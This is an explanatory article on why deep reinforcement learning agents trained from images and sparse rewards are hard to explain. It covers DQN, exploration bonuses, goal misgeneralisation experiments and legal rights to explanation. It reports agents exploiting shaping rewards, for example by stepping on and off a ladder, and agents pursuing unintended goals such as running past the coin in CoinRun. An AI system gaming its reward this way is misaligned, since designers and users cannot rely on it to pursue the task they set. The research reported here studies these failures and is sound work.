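# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents that learn from images and rare rewards

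## How an agent learns from images and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using numbers that score its actions rather than examples of correct behaviour. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program learns in a neural network, which can take the pixels of a camera image or game screen as input and output an action. Engineers do not specify which shapes in the image matter or how to respond to them, so they cannot look up the reason for an action afterwards. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply these reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found that researchers do not yet agree even on how to sort the methods.

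### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning its whole situation, and the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action.

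The key-and-door agent is an invented example. It plays a video game set in a single room, with a key on a ledge to the left, a locked door to the right and a skull that patrols the floor between them. It observes the last four frames of the screen in greyscale and has six actions: left, right, up, down, jump and wait. When its character touches the key, the key vanishes and a small key icon appears at the top of the screen, so each frame shows in two places whether the character holds the key. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the game). Touching the skull ends the episode with no reward. Every other step gives a reward of 0, including the one that picks up the key. A reward that is zero at almost every step, like this one, is called a sparse reward.

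What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The key-and-door agent has a discount factor of 0.99. If the door opens 100 steps from now, the return is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the character picks up the key after 40 of those steps, the return from that moment is $0.99^{60}$, about 0.55. Nothing else in the game favours a short route over a long one.

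A Q-value is the return the agent can expect after it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. At the start of the episode, with a perfect policy and the door 100 steps away, the Q-value of a step in the right direction is 0.366. The Q-value of "wait" is 0.362, because waiting delays the agent by only one step. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act perfectly by always taking the highest-valued action.

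Q-learning is a method for finding those values through repeated correction. After each step the agent applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

in which $s$ is the state, $a$ the action taken, $r$ the reward received, $s'$ the state that followed, and $\alpha$ a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with a fresh one: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

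Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first time the key-and-door agent opens the door, the value of that final action rises to 0.5. No earlier value changes, because every earlier step led to a state still worth 0. On the second success along the same route, the value of the action just before the last one rises to half of 0.99 × 0.5, about 0.25. Value spreads backwards one step per success, so it takes about sixty successes to reach the step where the character picked up the key. Working out which earlier actions produced a later reward is called credit assignment, and sparse rewards make it hard.

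### From pixels to action scores

A program can keep Q-values in a table if the environment has few states. Game screens almost never repeat exactly, so a table of screens would stay nearly empty. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values, called the deep Q-network. They trained it on games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s.

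The program first converts each frame of 210 by 160 colour pixels to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the latest four images, because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

The network is convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. In the 2013 version, the first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time and yield 16 maps of 20 by 20 values. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to those maps and yields 32 maps of 9 by 9. A third layer of 256 units combines all 2,592 values from every part of the screen. The last layer has one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output estimates that action's Q-value. The agent takes the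 action with the highest estimate. Training sets all the network's weights, roughly 680,000 when there are 18 actions.

Training follows the logic of the Q-learning update, but the program adjusts the network's weights instead of overwriting a table entry. Each small adjustment is meant to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate and the fresh estimate, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Changing the weights also alters the scores for every other screen, and consecutive screens look much alike, so learning from them in order is unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored up to a million recent frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of a later version of the agent published in *Nature* in 2015, reports that performance deteriorated severely without it. To try new things,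 the agent took a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

The 2013 agent used the same network design and settings on seven games, beating earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. Although the design worked across games, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. During training, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the network's Q-values are not forecasts of the game score.

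The key-and-door agent is a deep Q-network with six outputs, one score for each action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes value-based methods like this one from policy-based methods, whose networks directly output a probability for each action instead of a score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is among the most widely used policy-based methods.

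### When the reward almost never comes

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of learning from sparse reward. The player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps, with 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the first reward: the explorer climbs down a ladder, jumps onto a pole and then onto a raised platform, climbs down another ladder, walks left, jumps to avoid an enemy, climbs one more ladder and takes a golden key. A fall from a platform on the way kills the explorer. The deep Q-network scored 0 after 200 million frames. A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, also scored 0 after 72 hours of training in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

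Random play rarely reaches the key because the chances of completing each part of the route, such as getting down the ladder and crossing to the next platform, multiply. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the result at about one reward in every half a million random steps. They also describe a toy version, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent over the edge. With $N$ positions, a random agent needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward at the end, or about a million steps for 20 positions. Until the agent gets its first reward, every $r$ is 0, so Q-learning has no reward to spread backwards and the fresh estimates carry no information about which way to go.

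One way to address this is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching something new. The agent trains on $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the reward from the game and $i_t$ is the bonus. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) made the bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state. Because screens rarely repeat, they estimated that number using a statistical model of how familiar each screen was. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently moved through 15 rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict the output of another whose weights were random and fixed. The prediction is poor on unfamiliar screens, so they used its error as the bonus. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. However,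 *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods based on such bonuses fail to score at all on this game.

A bonus also makes it harder to explain later why an agent acts as it does. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the bonus alone, with no access to the score. These agents found more than half the rooms and collected rewards along the way, because keys open doors that lead to unfamiliar rooms. A spectator would wrongly say that such an agent fetches keys for the points.

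Reward shaping adds rewards that the designer chooses, usually for progress towards the goal. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, rewards for reaching hand-picked places in the first room raised the mean score from 0 to 400 and got the agent out of the room consistently. But the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. If the key-and-door agent received 0.1 each time it stepped onto a ladder, it could step on and off forever, collecting the reward every second step, for a return of about 5, compared with at most 1 for the door. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of addition leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$, so that stepping off the ladder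 takes away what stepping on it gained. Additions of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Demonstrations shorten the search. Salimans and Chen recorded one playthrough and started their agent in front of the key, where a single jump was enough to reach it. Once the agent succeeded often enough, they moved the starting point a little earlier in the recording, and repeated this until it started at the beginning of the game. The agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration. Its average score fell to 10,000 when they tested it with a 25% chance at every frame that the game would repeat the previous action. This suggests that much of what it had learned worked only close to the recorded route.

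Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses subgoals to divide a task into subtasks. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask and a low-level policy carries it out, so the agent needs fewer steps to get from one success to the next. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the key is worth 100 points and the door 300, with five facts: whether the explorer is at the left ladder, the middle ladder, the right ladder or the right-hand door, and whether it has the key.

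Deep reinforcement learning agents can now score highly on Montezuma's Revenge, at least in simulation. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran many copies of the game with simple random actions. Whenever the player died in one copy, they restarted it from the most promising position any copy had reached, judged by score and then by novelty. They then trained a network on the routes this search found, using the backward method of Salimans and Chen. The network scored 196,312 on average, compared with 43,791 for the best earlier method without knowledge specific to the game and 8,152 for random network distillation. The same approach taught a simulated robotic hand to open a door, drive a nail and move a ball from images, with success rates between 95% and 100%. The policy learned from a reward for completion alone, though the earlier search also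 used a reward for first touching the object. The search needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, which is seldom possible with physical robots. The trained Atari network still takes in 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, and a better search for rewards does not make its decisions easier to interpret.

### What counts as an explanation

An end user is a person who uses or supervises the agent, or is affected by its decisions, but did not build it. An explanation can sound plausible to an end user and still be wrong. Suppose the user asks why the key-and-door agent went left and is told "to fetch the key." If the key lay on the left in every training episode, the network may have learned to go left whenever the key icon is missing from the top of the screen, in which case it would go left even in a room with no key. A faithful explanation matches what actually drives the agent's decisions, whether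 or not it sounds plausible. Cheng and colleagues treat faithfulness as a measure of how closely the explanation reflects the agent's true policy.

A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the screen or a sentence about the key, is produced after training and doesn't change the network. Because the explanation is separate from the network, it may not match what the network does. The alternative is a policy that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Saulières calls such an explanation intrinsic, since the policy that chooses the actions also explains them.

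Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the agent jumped at a particular moment. A global explanation covers the agent's overall behaviour, for instance that it never approaches the door without the key. A bystander startled by one jump needs a local explanation, while a supervisor deciding whether to let the agent run unattended needs a global one. Many local explanations do not necessarily add up to a global one, because the agent may behave quite differently on screens that nobody asked about.

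## Why the resulting decisions are hard to explain

An engineer can print all of the key-and-door agent's roughly 680,000 weights, replay any episode and repeat the arithmetic behind any jump. But a person would not recognise anything in that arithmetic as a reason. Six separate causes contribute to this, and a method that addresses one often does not address the others.

### Pixels come without names

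A person looking at the game sees a key, a door and a skull, while the network receives 28,224 brightness values. Training adjusts the network's weights only to make its Q-value estimates more accurate, so none of the 256 units in the third layer has to stand for "holding the key". Dozens of units might share that information and mix it with the position of the skull, or one unit might respond to any bright patch at the top of the screen. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that tracing every parameter through a whole network is intractable, which leaves even experts unsure which features the network uses.

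The mismatch can show up when the images change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it. It had apparently learned to seek yellow objects more than lines. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in mazes with coloured crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings. Nobody could have predicted from the task description which feature would matter more.

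Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on a larger scale by altering the memory of Atari games while they ran. Most changes made a game easier or barely different. For example, they stopped all the cars in a road-crossing game and moved the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels. About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both versions. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games. IMPALA, an agent design with a larger network than the deep Q-network, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, and the other image-based agents did worse.

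The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects with their positions and colours instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still made them play much worse.

### The reason lies in the future

People usually explain an action by what it is meant to achieve. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. An explanation of this kind, such as "to fetch the key and open the door", refers to events up to 100 steps away. The key-and-door agent stores only one number per action, not the sequence of events needed for such an explanation.

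A Q-value combines the size, probability and delay of future rewards in a single number. A Q-value of 0.366 could mean that the agent is certain to open the door in 100 steps, or that it has an even chance of opening it in 31 steps and otherwise dying on the skull, since $0.5 \times 0.99^{31}$ is also 0.366. An end user would want to know which applies.

Yau and colleagues proved that nobody can, in general, use an agent's values to recover afterwards what future it expected. Their example has three decision points and no discounting. From the start, one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In the upper state, the first action gives a reward of 2 and the second gives 1; in the lower state, the rewards are reversed. Both opening actions therefore have a value of 2, so a user cannot tell from the values which state the agent expects each action to lead to.

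The proof concerns what can be learned from the values alone. Someone with a simulator can run the agent forward and see what it does, but the result may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues list several reasons, including chance events, differences between the training and test environments, and systematic errors in learning. In their blackjack example, an agent trained on little data overestimated how often it would go bust, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Replaying its games would show that it stopped early, but not that it overestimated the risk.

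### One reward marks no milestones

When rewards are frequent, they leave some clues about what mattered along the way. A sparse reward leaves almost none. If the best action leads to the door in $n$ steps and another action gets there one step later, their Q-values differ by

$$\gamma^{n} - \gamma^{n+1} = \gamma^{n}(1-\gamma).$$

With the key-and-door agent's discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

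| Steps to the door | Q-value of the best action | Q-value of an action that costs one step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.362 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.0490 | 0.0486 | 0.0005 |

When the reward is 100 steps away, the explanation "the agent moved left because left was worth 0.366 and waiting was worth 0.362" is accurate but useless, because the difference reflects only the step wasted by waiting. The difference is also smaller than the error one might expect in a network's estimates. If the network overestimates the value of waiting by 0.005, the agent waits because of that error. Q-values are more informative about danger. If a jump would land on the skull, its value is 0, and comparing that with 0.366 explains why the agent did not jump.

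Picking up the key makes success possible, but this step does not stand out in a plot of the agent's values over an episode either. Suppose an agent that never fails picks up the key after 40 of its 100 steps. The value of its best action rises from 0.542 just before the pickup to 0.547 just after it. This 1% rise is the same as on every other step of the route, including steps across empty floor. If the agent often died on the way to the ledge, the value would jump once it arrived, but the jump would reflect the danger it had survived.

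Some explanation methods split the reward into named types. In an earlier survey that shares its main title with Saulières's, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe how the Q-value then splits into one part per type:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a)$$

Here $c$ runs over the types of reward. A delivery robot's user could see that one route scores better on speed and another on safety. The key-and-door agent has a single type of reward, so the sum has one term and the user learns nothing new.

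### Training leaves habits behind

Exploration bonuses fade during training, and designers may remove a shaping reward once the agent can do the task. But the network keeps the weights it learned from these rewards, and later training changes them only where the task reward produces an error to correct.

Suppose the key-and-door agent once earned a bonus for climbing a ladder that leads nowhere, and still climbs it after the bonus has faded. If the detour adds six steps, the return from the start falls from 0.366 to 0.345. Training may take a long time to remove such a small loss. A spectator who knows only about the reward for the door will look for a purpose in the climb, but it has none in the current game. Ng and colleagues proved that some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but a trained network may stop short of that policy and keep the detour.

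The closest experimental evidence comes from Brown and Young, who studied a change of goal instead of a fading bonus. They used PPO to train agents on colour images of small mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of the agents for another three million steps on a second object. To test the agents' preferences, they placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

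The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for shapes and colours that were no longer related to the reward. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. These agents lost 0.1 for every step that did not reach the goal, so their reward was not sparse. Still, the result shows that the current reward can fail to fully explain what an image-based agent pursues, and that the rest of the explanation may lie in a stage of training that its users never hear about.

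### Many policies earn the same training score

A high score during training shows that an agent's policy works in the situations it met there. Other policies may work equally well in those situations but behave differently elsewhere. In one form of this problem, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

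Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on images from 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. The explanation that the agents were pursuing the coin was therefore wrong, even though it fit everything they did in training.

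Success rates alone can hide the failure, because an agent on its way to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that, in a rerun of the experiment, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage could come just from avoiding monsters and lava better.

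This behaviour fits the goal "move right", but the agent might instead have learned to approach the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which supports "move right".

The same network had a second output, the critic, which estimates the return and guides the policy's training. On 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest near the end of the level. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy took the agent past it. An explanation based on the critic would therefore have identified the wall as the goal, contrary to the agent's actions.

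To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues propose a formal definition. They compare two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the agent takes in a new setting: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, its probability if the agent is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed rule. The agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

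$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They computed both for paths on a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to rely on experiments like the one with the wall.

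Another of their games closely resembles the key-and-door task. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and testing reversed that ratio. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than rewards. If they are right, sparse reward makes this kind of error more likely, though they did not test that separately.

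More varied training can remove the error. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed why a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly scores at most 1 below the best possible return on each of those levels and matches it on the rest, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible average. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of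 that best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this policy meets the stopping condition.

In two of their three grid-based games, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, but in the third, 1% was enough. The proportion needed therefore depends on the game, so the 2% found in CoinRun is not a general rule. The researchers also tried training methods that search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods usually made agents more robust, but in a game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the available reward was wrong.

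Policies that behave identically can still respond to different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert, starting each from different random weights. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically in the task. Some of these networks differed in which inputs most affected their outputs. Combining such networks gave better results in changed environments than using a single one, so the differences had practical effects. The networks received lists of numbers rather than images, and learned from examples rather than rewards. But watching any agent, no matter how long, may not be enough to find out what its decisions depend on.

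Behaviour in new situations is partly predictable, however. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. They were right about roughly 90% of the pairs they had held back. They also predicted preferences with a simple model of each agent's training history. This suggests that a record of an agent's training can help explain its behaviour, at least in small mazes.

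### Memory hides part of the cause

The key-and-door agent acts on its last four frames, so it may jump in one case and wait in another even though the latest frame is the same in both.

Some agents have a much longer memory. As Saulières notes, engineers use recurrent neural networks when an agent observes only part of the state. A recurrent network keeps a set of internal numbers $h_t$ and updates them at every step from their old values and the new observation $o_t$:

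$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

Here $f$ is the learned update and $a_t$ is the action. Each $h_t$ depends on the one before, so any earlier frame in the episode can influence the current action.

If the designers moved the key to a second room and removed the key icon, the room with the door would look the same whether or not the character was holding the key. A recurrent agent could still learn to go to the door when it has the key and leave the room when it doesn't. An explanation that marks regions of the current frame could not show the reason for this choice, which might be a pickup 200 steps earlier. The agent's recurrent state would contain that information, but as numbers without readable labels, like the units that process the image.

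Memory makes an agent's decisions harder to explain, but the other problems can occur without it. The CoinRun agents had no recurrent memory and received one frame at a time, and they still pursued the wrong goal.

### Is the neural network to blame?

Researchers differ on how much of this difficulty comes from reinforcement learning itself rather than from deep networks. Qing and colleagues attribute the low explainability of these agents to their deep networks, and Saulières likewise names deep networks as a main source of opacity in AI models. But Milani and colleagues write that agents trained by reinforcement learning are already difficult to verify and predict, and that neural networks make the problem worse.

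Replacing the network with a table of Q-values would remove only some of these causes. If the table lists states such as "has key, at left ladder", it removes the problems of missing names and of unlabelled numbers in a recurrent memory. The hidden future remains a problem, since the counterexample by Yau and colleagues uses a table. The difference of 0.004 between moving and waiting also remains, because it depends only on the discount factor and the distance. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that a wrong goal can earn nearly the maximum reward in training holds whatever form the policy takes.

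A readable policy would still be easier to explain. If a table or a short list of rules contained "no key icon: go left", a reader could spot the mistake before anyone moved the key. The researchers had to build new levels to find such mistakes in a neural network. But making a policy readable does not prevent these mistakes. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that turn the screen into named objects and choose actions with decision trees. These agents did much better than the image-based agents, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 altered games, but they still failed on many changes to the gameplay. In Pong, both neural and symbolic agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

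The objection is therefore right about what an agent responds to, which is hard to tell because the network obscures it, but wrong about what an action is supposed to achieve, which is hard to tell because the reward is delayed. Someone explaining an image classifier faces only the first difficulty, because the classifier's output is not a step towards a later result.

### Does a one-sentence goal explain the behaviour?

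Sparse reward might also seem to make an agent easier to explain, because the reward itself is easy to describe. The key-and-door agent gets 1 for opening the door and nothing for anything else. That is its whole reward, and an end user can understand it without training. A reward that combines ten weighted terms, such as speed, comfort and energy use, would take a page to explain, and the user would still have to work out how the terms trade off. An agent rewarded only for completing its task also can't neglect the task to collect intermediate rewards.

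These advantages matter to someone who wants to check what the designers asked for. But one weakness of the sentence as an explanation of the agent's behaviour is that it applies equally to every action. "Because it gets 1 for opening the door" answers why the agent went left, why it waited and why it climbed a ladder, so it cannot help a user who wants to know why the agent did one thing and not another.

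A sentence stating the reward may also be false as a description of what the agent pursues. CoinRun's reward is just as easy to state and was correctly specified, but the agents ran past the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels changed their behaviour, even though the same sentence still described the reward. A reward describes how the agent was scored in training, and many policies can satisfy it.

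Frequent rewards don't guarantee that an agent pursues the goal a spectator would expect, either. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her captive joey and can score on the way by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize fighting enemies over the rescue. A spectator who explained the agent's actions by the game's story would be wrong, although the list of point values would have given a hint. Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward alone is not enough to produce agents that understand their task, disputing a 2021 hypothesis by Silver and colleagues that reward is enough.

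A one-sentence description of an agent's goal is more useful with a second sentence about what varied in training. Telling users that the coin was always at the far right in training would have prepared them for the CoinRun agent's behaviour much better than telling them the size of the reward. For the key-and-door agent, users need to know whether the key was always on the left-hand ledge during training.

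## What end users and regulators ask for

Few end users have encountered an agent trained exactly like the key-and-door agent, using only images and a single reward for success. The systems they encounter usually combine reinforcement learning with other training, and range from software that books restaurant tables to machines that can injure people. What people want to know about an agent, and what the law entitles them to know, depends on what the agent does and on their role.

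### Where people meet these agents

Robot arms are the closest match to the key-and-door agent. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented HIL-SERL, a system that trains a real arm to do tasks such as pushing a memory module into a motherboard. The arm learns from camera images and gets a reward only when a separate image classifier detects that the task is finished. People correct the arm's movements during training, which helps it reach its first success sooner. HIL-SERL is a laboratory system, and the robotic hand that Mhammedi and Cohan trained from images existed only in simulation.

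In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to the public, an agent that uses screenshots to operate a web browser with clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the underlying model, but its announcement did not describe the reward. The model had already learned from large amounts of text and images, so even a full description of the reward would explain only part of its behaviour.

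Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but their makers disclose little about how they train the driving software. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a given manoeuvre comes from reinforcement learning. Some developers do use it for vehicles. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners whose fields included autonomous driving, wind farms, game characters and recommender systems.

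### The questions people ask

In interviews, the ten practitioners, who all used explanation tools regularly, gave three purposes for them: catching abnormal decisions, finding the limits of an algorithm, and helping end users trust an agent to the right degree. The interviews are useful evidence about what developers need, but they are second-hand evidence about what end users need, because the practitioners build the agents themselves.

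One practitioner described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that it will miss the pedestrian or has failed to account for them, because the car behaves the same way in both cases but the driver should brake only in the second. A good answer to the driver's question, "why this action?", depends on what the network responded to.

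A user who would have braked is also asking why the agent didn't choose another action. Another practitioner told Wu and colleagues that when an agent does something no human would do, it is hard to tell a bad decision from a correct but sophisticated one. Comparing the agent's action with the one the person expected could settle this, if the comparison shows what each action would lead to.

Answering "What happens next?" requires knowing the agent's plans, and Yau and colleagues proved that one cannot in general infer these from the agent's values. To answer "When will it fail?", one has to examine the whole policy rather than a single decision.

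The last question, "what can I change?", comes mainly from people harmed by a decision. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that consumers cannot challenge an error or unfair treatment if they cannot see why an algorithm decided against them in credit, insurance, employment or housing. For example, an applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the outcome can check whether their income was recorded correctly.

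People also differ in how much time they have and what they can do with an answer. A passenger in a driverless taxi mostly wants to know what the car is about to do and whether a sudden stop is normal. A remote operator watching several cars may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, so needs to know beforehand where the cars tend to fail. A cyclist whom the car forces off the road asks for reasons afterwards, has no access to the car's screens or records, and never agreed to deal with it. An auditor has weeks to work with logs and a test track, and wants evidence about every kind of journey the car might make.

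Because of these differences, an explanation that helps one person can be dangerous for another. One of the practitioners suggested that a human could override any decision without a reasonable explanation. An operator who follows this rule will also accept a bad decision if a false explanation makes it sound reasonable. A passenger who hears the same explanation is misinformed too, but usually can't control the system.

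Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the policy as a whole. The users' questions can be sorted in the same way:

| Question | What the answer must cover | Suitable type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | One action | A saliency map, which is a heat map of the image regions that most affect the output, or the rule that applied if people can read the policy |
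| Why not another action? | One action and its alternative | A comparison of the expected outcomes of both actions |
| What happens next? | A sequence | A forecast of the events the agent expects |
| When will it fail? | The whole policy | Clips of its behaviour in varied situations, a readable model of the policy, and test results |
| What can I change? | One decision or its outcome | A counterfactual explanation, which shows a changed situation and the decision that would follow |

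An explanation of a suitable type may still be a bad one. The practitioners complained about tools that only repeated the agent's last few steps, and about abstract or mathematical explanations that took too much effort to read. One had used a tool on a deep Q-network and found that it worked on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but not on all Atari games.

### Explaining a decision about a person

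Some legal provisions give people the right to an explanation of decisions about them. Others require companies to make a product safe and to equip someone to supervise it. Meeting these requirements may involve explanations, but the provisions don't entitle the person affected to one. Most controllers trained on images fall under the second kind of provision, if they fall under either.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that an automated process makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person or has the person's explicit consent, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions.

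Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require a company to give anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the company collects personal data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access.

The EU Court of Justice clarified this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell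 which of their data it used and how. Providing an algorithm is not enough, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. Faithfulness is also a legal requirement, because the explanation must describe the principles "actually applied", and a plausible account that does not match the system's calculation would not do so. The information must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides what the person may see. A court can examine them in private,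 according to the Data Protection Hub's case note on C-203/22.

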